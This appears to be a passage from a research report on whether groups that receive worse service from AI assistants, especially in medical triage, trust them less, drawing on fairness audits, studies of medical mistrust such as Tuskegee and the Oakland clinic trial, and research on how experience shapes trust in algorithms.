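OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) found that users' names led to differences in responses that reflected a harmful stereotype in about 0.1 percent of cases overall, and in up to about 1 percent in some areas with older models. Story writing produced the most of these differences. OpenAI has since made this test part of its standard evaluations.

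The use of real requests is a major strength, since hardly anyone writes to an assistant in the style of the invented biographies. But the result is weaker for race than for gender, because the model's judgments about stereotypes matched those of human raters more than 90 percent of the time on gender and less often on race, so it may have missed some racial stereotypes. The study also used only the first message of each conversation, and OpenAI was testing its own product on private data that outsiders cannot examine. Because every group's requests had the same wording, the study could not detect worse service caused by dialect or fluency.

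### A test of urgent medical advice

An independent test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's assistant for health questions, is more relevant to high-stakes decisions. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 descriptions of medical problems, and three doctors decided how urgently each one needed care. The researchers submitted each description in 16 versions and got 960 responses. The versions varied the user's race and gender, whether there was an obstacle to getting care, and whether the message included a remark that might bias the advice, such as one from someone playing down the symptoms. The messages were in the first person, so the user was also the patient, and they stated a race only for Black users.

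For problems that clearly needed care within two days, the assistant recommended too little urgency in 19 of 112 responses to Black users (17.0 percent) and 16 of 112 responses to users whose race was unstated (14.3 percent). The figures were also 19 of 112 for women and 16 of 112 for men. Neither difference was statistically significant. In borderline cases, race and gender had no significant effect on whether the advice changed.

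Failing to find a gap here is not evidence that none exists. The estimated odds of too little urgency were 1.96 times as high for Black users as for others, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.51 to 7.53, so the true odds could be about half as high or more than seven times as high. Ramaswamy and colleagues accept in their reply to the journal's reviewers that the result does not rule out a clinically important disadvantage for Black patients.

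The interval is so wide partly because one scenario produced most of the errors. Of the 35 responses that recommended too little urgency, 28 were about the same asthma attack. The assistant made that error in 28 of its 32 responses to the scenario, so race could make little difference there. One reviewer pointed out that the model wasn't really tested 960 times if most of the variations had no effect on its output. To detect a modest racial gap, researchers would need many more scenarios in which the assistant is right about half the time.

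Remarks about the symptoms had a much clearer effect than race or gender. In borderline cases, the advice changed in 13.3 percent of responses when the message contained such a remark and in 3.3 percent when it did not. If members of one group more often repeat what a relative said about their symptoms, they could get different advice even if race and gender had no effect on the model's responses.

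Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that the messages resembled an exam. The assistant had to choose one of four letters and use only the information given, and it could not ask questions. The researchers gave the asthma case to five other models, testing each model 25 times in each of two formats. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times when it had to choose a letter and all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. Two Google models showed a similar pattern, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

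The critique is convincing about the rate of errors, though Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not get access to ChatGPT Health. It does not settle whether race or gender affects the answers, because a format that changes how urgent an answer appears could hide a difference between groups or create one. When the researchers ran all 16 versions of two of the original emergencies, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, so neither race nor gender changed its recommendation in those cases. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in only 7 of 16 versions of the asthma case and 9 of 16 versions of a diabetic emergency, but its answers varied particularly when the message contained a biasing remark.

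### When the patient is not the person asking

Some of the most worrying results come from tests that change the patient described but not the person asking. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a study in which Mahmud Omar and other researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds and identical clinical details. Across more than 1.7 million recommendations, the models more often recommended advanced scans for high-income patients and no further testing for low-income patients.

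They were also much more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, even when there was no clinical need, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. The harm from these errors is harder to judge than the harm from a missed emergency. An unnecessary trip to hospital wastes time and money, and an unnecessary psychiatric assessment may be humiliating. But more urgent care can also catch something a doctor would have missed.

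In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested the newer GPT-5 on 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case that carried one of several LGBTQIA+ labels, whereas GPT-4o had done so in 41 to 73 percent of cases for comparable groups.

Other studies of this kind have found less disparity. UCLA's *Conversational artificial intelligence/large language model can accurately diagnose and triage health conditions* reports that GPT-4's performance did not vary with the patient's race or ethnicity, but the study used only 45 cases. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, rewrote real emergency records with 12 combinations of sex and race, producing 2,280 versions. They found that differences between the sexes were larger in some racial groups than in others, a pattern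 that comparing race alone would have partly hidden.

These studies bear most directly on hospitals that use AI to make decisions about patients. Like the evidence on the health-cost algorithm, they support the patients in Nong and Platt's survey who doubted that their health system would use AI responsibly. They are weaker evidence about someone who describes her own symptoms to an assistant, because she can leave out her income or sexuality, and a model may respond differently to a user than to a clinician. The ChatGPT Health test did examine responses to users, but it did not vary sexuality or housing. It covered poverty only through obstacles such as a lack of insurance, which had no significant effect.

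### Whether the groups with worse service trust less

The newest commercial models in these group comparisons are GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and their developers have since released stronger ones, so the size of any gap in the assistants people use in December 2026 is uncertain. GPT-5's results are a reason not to assume that newer models treat everyone more equally.

**People with less education or income.** Low trust and evidence of worse service coincide best in this group. In NORC's survey, people with less education were 20 points less likely than graduates to trust information from AI. But the service gap looks too small to explain all of that difference. Suppose an assistant is right 84 percent of the time for graduates and 80 percent of the time for everyone else, and people's reliance thresholds are spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent. The accuracy gap would change the right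 decision only for the 8 percent of people with thresholds between 80 and 84 percent. Higher stakes, less experience of AI or mistaken beliefs could also contribute to the less educated group's lower trust. Less educated participants gained the most from the assistant in the Argentine experiment, so an assistant that gives them worse answers can still be useful to them.

The evidence of worse service is strongest for people who write less fluent English, but the surveys do not report trust by fluency. Some of these users may trust assistants too much, because they have more difficulty spotting a badly written answer and may compare the assistant with having no help in English.

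**Women.** Women report somewhat less trust than men, but they have little reason, based on the tests, to expect less accurate answers. Names did not affect answer quality in OpenAI's study, and the gender label had a tiny effect on investment advice. There are two main exceptions. The health test was inconclusive, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues found Claude 3 Opus less accurate for women than for men on the misconception questions. Women's greater aversion to uncertainty in the *PNAS Nexus* experiment explains their caution better than a service gap does.

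**Black Americans** are no more negative about AI than White Americans on general questions, and the tests broadly support taking the same view of assistants. Neither names nor race labels had a clear effect on answers to requests in standard English. The evidence of worse service comes from requests in African American English, mostly to weaker models, and from hospital decisions about patients labelled as Black. A Black patient could therefore reasonably trust an assistant to explain a diagnosis but object if her hospital used the same model to decide who gets a scan.

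## What research on medical mistrust shows

For decades, medical researchers have studied what distrust does to the people who hold it, which the trials of AI assistants cannot show. Most of this work has been among Black Americans, and some researchers have tried to measure how much distrust shortens lives.

### How researchers measure it

Shukla, Schilt-Solberg and Gibson-Scipio (2025), in *Medical Mistrust*, reviewed 95 articles and concluded that medical mistrust is a suspicion of harm, not just a lack of trust. Some of those articles treat mistrust as a way for members of minority groups to protect themselves.

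The Group-Based Medical Mistrust Scale is a common measure. Patients rate 12 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). *Medical Mistrust Among Black Patients with Serious Illness* (Cueva, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) lists them all. Six are about suspicion, such as whether people of the patient's ethnic group cannot trust doctors and health workers. Three are about whether different ethnic groups get the same care, and three are about support, such as whether doctors hide information from the patient's group. Researchers reverse the scores on the four favourable statements, so a higher total means more mistrust.

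Al-Hasan, Rich and colleagues (2025) gave the scale to 833 people with newly diagnosed liver cancer in Texas and Florida between 2018 and 2023 (*Racial and ethnic differences in social determinants of health among patients*). They classed an average score above 3 as high mistrust. The table shows percentages.

| | White | Hispanic | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| High mistrust overall | 0.7 | 3.3 | 14.2 |
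| My group should be suspicious of modern medicine | 3.5 | 10.5 | 21.1 |
| Doctors don't take my group's complaints seriously | 5.9 | 10.0 | 20.9 |
| Doctors hide information from my group | 5.5 | 13.9 | 22.6 |
| Doctors have treated me badly because of my ethnicity | 3.5 | 4.8 | 12.2 |

Black patients were far more likely than White patients to have high mistrust, but about 86 percent of Black patients did not. The sample leaves out people who never reached a cancer clinic because they mistrust doctors, and a third of eligible patients did not complete the survey.

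Cueva and colleagues found much more mistrust among 72 seriously ill Black patients, most of them poor, at a public hospital in Seattle. Their average total was 36.6 out of 60, or 3.05 per statement, so a patient with the average score would narrowly meet Al-Hasan and colleagues' standard for high mistrust.

The scale measures suspicion without testing whether it is mistaken. One statement is that people of different ethnic groups receive the same kind of care in most hospitals. Anyone who disagrees gets a higher mistrust score, even though researchers have documented unequal care many times. Suppose a patient is certain that care is unequal and that doctors have treated her unfairly because of her ethnicity, so she scores 5 on each of the four statements about unequal or unfair treatment. She scores 2 on each of the other eight because she doesn't think doctors are hiding anything or that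 her group should avoid them. Her total is 36, one point short of high mistrust, and the beliefs that raised it may all be true. A difference in scores between two groups therefore cannot show that the higher-scoring group is miscalibrated.

### The disclosure of the Tuskegee study

Patients with high mistrust tend to use less medical care. Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, cite a survey of 600 African American men in barbershops, in which more mistrustful men had two to three times the odds of putting off check-ups and tests for blood pressure and cholesterol. But a man whom doctors have treated badly may both mistrust them and have trouble getting an appointment, so the correlation doesn't show that mistrust caused the delay. To get closer to a cause, Alsan and Wanamaker studied what happened after the Tuskegee syphilis study became public in 1972.

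From 1932 the US Public Health Service followed about 600 Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, to observe the course of untreated syphilis. Roughly two-thirds had the disease. Most of the men believed they were getting treatment, and the researchers kept observing them after an effective treatment existed. The press revealed the study in 1972, and it ended that year.

Alsan and Wanamaker expected the news to affect Black men most, especially those living near Tuskegee. They tested this with a triple difference. Suppose that after 1972 Black men near Tuskegee go from five doctor's visits a year to four, while White men there go from five to 5.5. Black men have fallen behind by 1.5 visits. Some of that could be due to a national change affecting Black men everywhere, so the researchers make the same comparison far from Tuskegee. If Black men there stay at five visits and White men again rise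 to 5.5, Black men have fallen behind by 0.5. The estimated effect of living near Tuskegee is the difference between 1.5 and 0.5, or one fewer visit a year. The actual study used distance as a continuous measure and also repeated the comparison with Black women in place of White men.

The Incidental Economist's *Trust in doctors, care seeking, and men's health* gives the main results from an early version of Alsan and Wanamaker's paper on the disclosure of the Tuskegee study. For each standard deviation closer to Tuskegee, older Black men's contacts with doctors fell by 1.29 a year relative to White men and 0.97 relative to Black women, a drop of 20 to 30 percent. Their death rates rose by about 4 percent relative to White men and 7 percent relative to Black women. Alsan and Wanamaker calculate that the disclosure cut Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.5 years, about 35 percent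 of the gap between Black and White men in 1980.

The timing supports them. In the 1960s Black Americans were catching up with white Americans. The share of Black men aged 45 to 74 who had seen a medical professional in the past year rose from 54 percent in 1963–64 to 64 percent in 1967–68, and the racial gap in death rates was narrowing. In the early 1970s the gap in death rates began to widen again among older men, but not among women or young children.

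Alsan and Wanamaker's argument is open to doubt for several reasons, and its weakest part is the claim that trust fell. The survey they used asked about trust in doctors only in 1998, 26 years after the disclosure, so they could compare Black men near Tuskegee with those farther away, but couldn't compare trust before and after the disclosure. They have much stronger evidence that doctor visits fell.

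The New York Times' *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?* (2016) raises other objections. A circle around Tuskegee covers almost exactly the Deep South, where Black men's health could have worsened for many reasons. The medical system may also have turned Black men away, which would have reduced visits even if the men's attitudes hadn't changed. And the effect appeared only in men, though Black women surely heard the same news. Alsan and Wanamaker argue that most women had already dealt with doctors when they gave birth, so they could weigh the news against their own experience. That is plausible, but giving birth in a hospital can also lower a woman's trust in doctors.

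The strongest challenge came in 2024, when the economist Robert Kaestner published *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment* in Econ Journal Watch. He reassessed the data and concluded that the original analysis used unsupported assumptions and faulty methods, and that it gives no credible evidence that the Tuskegee study raised Black men's mortality. The journal invited Alsan and Wanamaker to reply. An agreement with the government prevents Kaestner from sharing his data, so other researchers cannot easily check his work either. The 1.5-year figure is best treated as a disputed upper estimate, not as the known effect of mistrust.

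Kaestner still thinks it plausible that the Tuskegee study created mistrust. How much of today's mistrust comes from the study affects whether it is calibrated, because mistrust based mainly on events before 1972 might be out of date. The historian Alice Dreger told the newspaper that Black patients see plenty of reasons for mistrust around them now and "don't have to look back 40 years." The patients in Seattle mostly talked about their own treatment. One asked why his pain medication had not gone up, was told it was a good point, and got no further response.

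### The Oakland experiment

In *Does Diversity Matter for Health?*, Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2019) tested whether a doctor's race affects which preventive care Black men accept. They recruited 1,374 men, mostly in barbershops around Oakland, California, and offered them $50 to attend a free Saturday clinic. About half came, and the analysis covers 637. Those who came were poorer and less healthy than those who stayed away.

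The researchers randomly assigned each man one of fourteen male doctors, six Black and eight non-Black. Each man first sat alone with a tablet that showed his doctor's photograph and chose which tests he wanted. He could change his choices after he met the doctor, who had instructions to encourage every service. The table shows the percentage of men with a non-Black doctor who chose each service, and how many percentage points higher or lower the figure was for men with a Black doctor.

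| Service | Before meeting, non-Black doctor | Difference with Black doctor | After meeting, non-Black doctor | Difference with Black doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 56 | +2.5 | 72 | +10.7 |
| Body mass index | 50 | +2.3 | 60 | +16.1 |
| Diabetes test | 37 | +5.0 | 42 | +20.4 |
| Cholesterol test | 35 | +1.0 | 36 | +25.6 |
| Flu vaccine (no payment) | 20 | −0.9 | 18 | +10.0 |

The doctor's race made no significant difference when the men had seen only a photograph, which counts against the idea that they simply disliked doctors of another race. It made a large difference after they had talked with the doctor. Non-Black doctors persuaded more men to have their blood pressure and weight checked but hardly changed their minds about procedures that needed a needle. Black doctors increased uptake of every service, including those that needed a needle.

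The study had only 14 doctors, so two or three unusually persuasive ones could produce this pattern. To check, the researchers recalculated the result for all 3,003 ways of labelling six of the 14 doctors as Black. By this test, the differences for diabetes, cholesterol and flu are unlikely to be chance, but those for blood pressure and body mass index could be. The effect was still about 11 points when the researchers left out the most successful Black doctor and the least successful non-Black one.

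These results bear on calibration. At least a quarter of the men would have accepted a finger-prick cholesterol test from one doctor and refused it from another, though the test is equally useful whoever does it. Unless they expected worse care after the test, one of those choices was a mistake. One man refused the flu vaccine because he was afraid of "being experimented on." Alsan and colleagues point out that he was in an experiment, so he was wrong only about what it was testing.

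The reason the Black doctors did better is less clear. Alsan and colleagues favour communication as the explanation. Men with a Black doctor were about 10 percentage points more likely to bring up other health matters, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. Some evidence suggests that trust also mattered. Among the fifty men who had said beforehand that they would "not at all" trust a doctor to make decisions for them, having a Black doctor raised uptake of blood tests and vaccines by 14 points more than it did among men who trusted doctors completely. Across the full range of mistrust, though, the link between mistrust and the effect of having a Black doctor was weaker and could be due to chance.

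The Black doctors may also have been better doctors, or at least more persuasive. Against this, the men rated both groups equally highly, and the non-Black doctors were more likely to specialise in internal medicine. Twelve clients who were not Black were less likely to accept blood tests or vaccines from the Black doctors, so those doctors were probably not better with everyone, though 12 people are too few to be sure. But the doctors had no script, so the Black doctors may have tried harder with Black patients, or known from experience what worried them. The researchers randomised which doctor each patient saw but not what the doctor said, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of trust from the effects of communication or effort.

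In the study's best-known estimate, Alsan and colleagues calculated that Black doctors would prevent about 16 deaths from cardiovascular disease a year for every 100,000 Black men, closing 19 percent of the gap of 82 per 100,000 between Black and White men. The experiment measured which tests men chose but not how long they lived, so they combined its results with published simulations of how many deaths screening prevents. The calculation assumes that every man with a bad result gets the recommended treatment and keeps to it, and that there are enough Black doctors, who make up about 4 percent of American physicians. About a quarter of Black patients in a national survey already had a Black doctor, so today's death rates include part of the benefit. However, patients may also follow a Black doctor's advice more closely after the test, which would increase the effect.

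### Whether mistrust responds to evidence

If medical mistrust were a fixed attitude, new facts would not change it. Two bodies of evidence suggest that they do.

Companies test most new drugs on few Black patients. In *Representation and Extrapolation* (Alsan, Durvasula and colleagues, 2022), 72 percent of the doctors surveyed said patients had asked whether a new medicine would "work in people like me." The researchers also told 275 Black and White patients with high blood pressure about a real drug trial that had run at two sites, one with a larger share of Black participants. Each patient read about one site, and the drug's effectiveness was the same in both cases. Black patients who read about the more representative site were 20 percentage points more likely to believe that the drug would work as well for them as it had in the trial. This closed the gap with White patients, whose answers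 did not differ significantly between sites.

In a separate experiment with hypothetical diabetes drugs, doctors were more willing to prescribe a drug if its trial had included more Black patients. The effect was about half as large as that of a comparable increase in the drug's effectiveness, and close to zero among doctors who rarely saw Black patients. Both experiments measured what people said they believed or would do, rather than their actual behavior.

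The Black patients' doubts are hard to call a mistake. Alsan and colleagues cite a review of 290 American drug approvals in which about 80 percent did not report results for Black patients separately. Where companies did report them, 98 percent found no difference in benefit and 91 percent found none in side effects. Another review of analyses done after drugs went on sale found differences for nearly 20 percent of new drugs. So a Black patient who hears only that a drug passed its trial should expect it to work for her, but with somewhat less confidence than a White patient. If she refuses every drug that companies tested mainly on White people, she will turn down many that would help.

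The other case is COVID-19 vaccines. Black Americans were more hesitant about them than White Americans at the end of 2020, and many commentators blamed Tuskegee. Padamsee, Bond and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy Among Black and White Individuals in the US*, surveyed adults repeatedly from December 2020 to June 2021. Hesitancy fell faster among Black respondents, who more quickly came to believe that they needed the vaccines to protect themselves and their communities. By September 2021, 70 percent of Black adults and 71 percent of White adults told KFF, a health research organisation, that they had had at least one dose.

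A lasting suspicion of government medicine would not have faded in nine months. Many of the hesitant seem to have been waiting to see what happened to other people, which was sensible with a new vaccine if they could avoid infection in the meantime, though some caught the virus first. But 2021 also brought easier access, local campaigns and a dangerous new variant, so we can't tell from the surveys how much of the change came from evidence about safety. The change was also slower in some places. *Memory of Tuskegee impacted vaccine uptake among Black Americans in the South* (2024) describes a University of Georgia study in which Black residents near Tuskegee were much slower than their White neighbours to get vaccinated.

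### Right about the risk and still worse off

Sometimes the suspicion is correct. A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen is in the blood. Dark skin absorbs more of the light, which can make the reading too high. Amal Jubran and Martin Tobin reported less accurate readings in Black patients as early as 1990, but hospitals kept using oximeters in much the same way for everyone. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) compared the readings with laboratory tests of arterial blood. When the device showed a reassuring 92 to 96 percent, the true level was below 88 percent in 11.7 percent of measurements from Black patients and 3.6 percent of those from White patients.

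A Black patient who felt breathless and doubted a normal reading had better grounds for doubt than a White patient in the same situation. This was because manufacturers and hospitals did not act on a known difference, whether or not anyone intended her harm. In the terms used for AI assistants, this is a service gap, and lower trust is the calibrated response.

Yet she should not refuse the device, because in about 88 percent of those measurements from Black patients, the true level was not dangerously low. Her doubt is most useful if it leads her to ask for a blood test when the reading doesn't fit how she feels.

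Patients can also be right that their group gets worse care in general and still benefit from accepting it. Suppose that treatment for high blood pressure turns out well for 80 percent of a hospital's White patients and 65 percent of its Black patients, because doctors there listen to Black patients less. If a bad outcome harms a patient as much as a good one helps, compared with no treatment, the reliance threshold is 50 percent. A Black patient who believes the hospital serves people like her worse is right, but she is still better off, on average, being treated there, because 65 percent is above the threshold.

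One of the patients in Seattle came from a family that relied on home remedies and did not go to doctors or emergency rooms. His brother died of colon cancer, which the patient thought doctors could have stopped if his brother had gone in time. Another patient became suspicious when a therapist adjusted his breathing machine, and he unplugged it an hour later. People with their experience of hospitals may have good reasons for suspicion, but avoiding or stopping treatment can still harm them.

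Some mistrust also rests on false beliefs. Alsan and Wanamaker cite a study of Black men with HIV who had trouble keeping to their treatment. Of these men, 63 percent held a conspiracy belief, such as that the government had brought HIV into the Black population. Those who did were less likely to take their medication as prescribed. Tuskegee makes these beliefs easier to understand, but it isn't evidence that the drugs don't work.

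### How far the comparison with AI goes

Writers who argue that distrust of AI will harm disadvantaged groups often have something like this medical history in mind. The comparison works well for AI that hospitals use on patients, but less well for assistants that people choose to consult. Someone else chooses the oximeter or risk score used on a patient, and the patient cannot see its errors. Patients also could not have detected the gap in the health-cost algorithm.

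The biggest difference between medical care and AI assistants is how well researchers have established the benefit. Large trials have shown that treating high blood pressure prevents strokes and deaths, so a man who avoids the doctor is very likely giving up something valuable. There is no comparable evidence for asking an assistant about symptoms. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, the people using AI chose what to do no better than those using their usual sources. The medical research shows that distrusting something beneficial can harm people, but it can't establish that a particular use of an assistant is beneficial.

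People who avoid doctors also usually have fewer alternatives than people who avoid AI assistants. A man who won't see a doctor can't prescribe himself blood pressure tablets, so he usually goes without treatment. Someone who ignores an assistant can generally still search the web or call a clinic. The difference is smaller when a person has no doctor, no lawyer and little confidence in searching.

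People can also check some of an assistant's answers themselves, though seldom the medical ones. Preventive medicine is harder to judge from experience, because a patient who takes a tablet for 20 years never finds out whether it prevented a stroke. Being able to check answers gives users a way to correct mistaken distrust, or mistaken trust, that the men in Oakland did not have.

A doctor can usually see a patient's race, while an assistant may receive only typed text. Several statements on the mistrust scale, such as the one about hiding information from the patient's group, describe treatment that depends on knowing the patient's group. An assistant can learn a user's group from dialect, a name or stored details, but the user has some control over what she types.

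Medical mistrust doesn't seem to carry over automatically to AI. Black patients mistrust doctors more than White patients do, but in Pew's surveys Black adults were no more negative about AI in general than White adults, and slightly more of them used chatbots for medical advice. One possible reason, which Pew's figures don't test, is that people who expect a doctor to dismiss their complaints would rather ask a machine first. If so, the accuracy of assistants matters more for these users, because they are less likely to have a doctor who would catch a wrong answer.

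## Whether experience corrects distrust

Someone who wrongly distrusts an assistant might discover her mistake by using it, but only if she keeps asking it questions and learns which answers were right. Each condition fails more often than one might expect.

### How trust in a system forms

Hoff and Bashir's 2015 model, summarised in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024), divides trust in automation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on circumstances, such as how risky the task is and how confident the person feels that day. Learned trust comes from what they know about the particular system. *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (2024) explains that some learned trust exists before first use, based on things like the brand's reputation, and the rest develops during use.

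Groups can differ in any of these layers. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) cites research in which Mexican citizens were more likely than US citizens to trust automated decision aids, and treats this as a difference in disposition. Circumstances also matter. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), Park, Varadarajan and colleagues offered 121 people a choice of AI advisors. Participants chose no advisor 12 percent of the time when they would only consult it, and 38 percent of the time when it would act on their behalf. A patient who expects a hospital's chatbot to treat her as its staff did has formed her view before using it. An assistant's answers directly affect only the trust that develops during use.

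Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, model this kind of learning with a simple rule. Let v be the probability a person gave to an answer being right, and let g be 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Her baseline trust b then becomes

b + α(g − v),

where α is how fast she learns. If she expected the assistant to be right 80 percent of the time, a right answer raises b by 0.2α and a wrong one lowers it by 0.8α, so one wrong answer cancels out four right ones. This may look like an overreaction, but if the assistant really is right four times in five, the rises and falls balance and her trust stays where it should be. (Li and Steyvers let people learn at different speeds from right and wrong answers, which can upset the balance.)

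In one experiment, 200 people watched moving dots while an AI named the more common colour and stated its confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. Over 50 rounds, the judgments of people with a consistently underconfident AI improved from 62 to 88 percent correct, and those of people with an overconfident AI improved from 55 to 87 percent. People had much more trouble when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, and 44 percent of that group barely learned.

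So people can learn to correct for an AI that is better than it sounds, at least in ideal conditions. Participants found out whether the AI was right even when they had rejected its answer, whereas someone who ignores an assistant's advice about a lease will rarely find out that it was good.

### What people do after seeing errors

Seeing a system's track record can also lead people to a worse choice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to use application data to predict how well business students had done. Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts and had to choose between their own forecasts and a statistical model's. Before choosing, some saw 15 practice forecasts made by the model, by themselves or by both, along with the true results.

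People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even though it was more accurate. The same thing happened when the task was to rank US states by airline passengers, where human forecasters' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83 percent of the people who saw both records saw the model do better, and even they tended to choose it less often than people who had not seen it perform.

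Participants seem to have learned more from the model's mistakes than from their own. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of five among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own forecasts did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. Their loss of confidence in the model was partly reasonable, because the model missed a student's true rank by about 23 percentiles on average. Their mistake was failing to notice that their own forecasts missed by about 27.

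Participants also had to choose one forecaster for all ten paid predictions. A person using an assistant can keep half of a letter and rewrite the rest, which should make errors easier to tolerate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them even slightly.

In the 2015 paper, participants who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose a human, as Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation*. The paper therefore doesn't prove that people dislike algorithms in general, although later writers often cite it as proof. In one of Logg, Minson and Moore's experiments, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds (he weighed 164) and could then revise their guess. They moved 45 percent of the way towards the advice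 if they thought an algorithm had produced it, and 30 percent if they thought it came from other people. The preference weakened when people chose between an algorithm and their own estimate. National security professionals relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

The two sets of findings are consistent if people trust machines highly at first and trust them less after seeing mistakes. People seem to treat language models the same way. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had people discuss difficult reasoning questions with an advisor. Reliance on language models was high from the start and fell only when participants saw evidence of inaccuracy. In one experiment, participants followed language models 83 percent of the time and human advisors 65 percent of the time.

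A loss of trust can last. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) reports that as few as five confidently wrong answers reduced trust over many later interactions. But *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), a study of a bathing robot, found that trust fell when the robot began making errors, and that this trust then almost fully recovered even though the errors continued. Those participants stayed until the end of the experiment, whereas people outside a laboratory can stop using a system before their trust recovers.

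### The hot stove effect

A person who overestimates an AI assistant keeps using it, sees its errors and lowers her opinion. If she underestimates it, she stops using it and doesn't see the evidence that would correct her. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes this as a general problem with learning from experience, using the example of someone who burns her hand on a stove and may never touch it again, and so never learn that it is usually cold.

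Suppose an assistant is right 80 percent of the time for group A and 70 percent for group B. Everyone's reliance threshold is 50 percent, so everyone would benefit from using it. People quit for good if at least two of their first three answers are wrong, and afterwards they judge the assistant by those three answers. Those who stay eventually learn its true accuracy. The table shows the results in percent.

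| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80 | 70 |
| Share who quit | 10 | 22 |
| Average accuracy seen by those who quit | 31 | 29 |
| Average belief across the whole group | 75 | 61 |
| Average belief after the developer raises B's accuracy to 80 | 75 | 69 |

A 10-point service gap doubles the share of users who leave and produces a 14-point gap in average belief, so after using the assistant, the groups differ more in belief than in the service they received. When the developer removes the service gap, the group B users who stayed notice the improvement, but those who left do not. A 6-point gap in belief remains, all of it mistaken. A survey at that stage would show that group B trusts the assistant less, but testing the assistant would show no difference in service that explains it.

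People who arrive more wary can abandon an assistant even if it serves them as well as it serves everyone else. If they quit when any of their first three answers is wrong, 49 percent of them will leave an assistant that is right 80 percent of the time. Their wariness could come from the bad record of another institution, such as a hospital or a benefits office.

More patience would help, but it would also lead people to put up with bad assistants for longer. If people quit only when at least five of their first ten answers were wrong, 3 percent of group A and 15 percent of group B would leave. But with an assistant that is wrong 60 percent of the time, a patient user would typically get six wrong answers before deciding. Denrell and March make the general point that protection against rejecting good options too early makes people more likely to persist with bad ones. Quitting early may be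 sensible for a person who would lose her rent money over one wrong answer, even if she turns out to have been unlucky.

Few people stop using a technology completely, but the problem remains if they only use it less. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives the example of someone who tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average result was good but only once more if it was bad. When the option's true average is zero, about 59 percent of such people end up with an average below zero. This happens because a lucky start is diluted by ten new results and an unlucky one by only one. An average of +1 after two tries is expected to shrink to about 0.17, but an average of −1 only to −0.67.

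Denrell proves that this can happen even to learners who weigh all their evidence correctly. Most of them can end up with beliefs that are too low, although their errors cancel out on average across the population. The bias fades as they gain experience. He cites good support for the effect from experiments on risk-taking, and a field study of company executives. Neither setting is much like using a chatbot, so the effect is only a plausible explanation of why people give up on AI assistants.

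If it does apply, bad early experiences could explain some of what looks like a group's cautious temperament, as Denrell and March suggest for risk aversion in general. People who quit using an assistant might correct their impression by hearing from friends who kept using it. But reports from others can also preserve a bad impression. Denrell notes that negative product reviews tend to persist because they deter customers who might have written better ones.

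### Whether familiarity brings trust

American adults who use AI more also trust it more, according to a NORC survey. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) found the same pattern for ChatGPT among university students. These correlations don't show that distrustful people would trust AI more if they tried it.

The example of groups A and B shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose everyone in group A starts out believing, correctly, that the assistant is right 80 percent of the time. After some of them quit, current users still believe 80 percent and former users believe 31 percent. A survey would find a large difference in trust between users and non-users, even though using the assistant has raised nobody's trust in the long run and the group's average has fallen from 80 to 75 percent.

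Studies that follow the same people over time are more informative, and their results are mixed. *Dear Diary* (Butler, 2024) reports a randomised trial and a three-week diary study of AI coding tools at a large software company. With use, developers came to see the tools as more useful and enjoyable, but their views on whether AI-written code was trustworthy did not change.

Shah, Porter and colleagues (*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, 2025) surveyed 71 computer science students before and after a lesson on GitHub Copilot, and again after a ten-day project with it. Trust rose on average, but students gave Copilot's incorrect suggestions as one of their main reasons for trusting it less. After the project, many concluded that Copilot needs a competent programmer to check its work. This looks more like calibration than a simple gain in trust, but the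 study had no comparison group, and the lesson included demonstrations of what Copilot does well.

Trust can also rise without much evidence that it should. *Authorship Drift* (2026) followed 302 people as they wrote with a language model. Their trust in it rose by an average of 0.11 points per exchange on a seven-point scale, and declined steadily for only 1 percent of them. Participants' confidence in their own ability fell at about the same rate. A person who comes to think less of her own writing will rely on the assistant more, even if her opinion of it stays the same.

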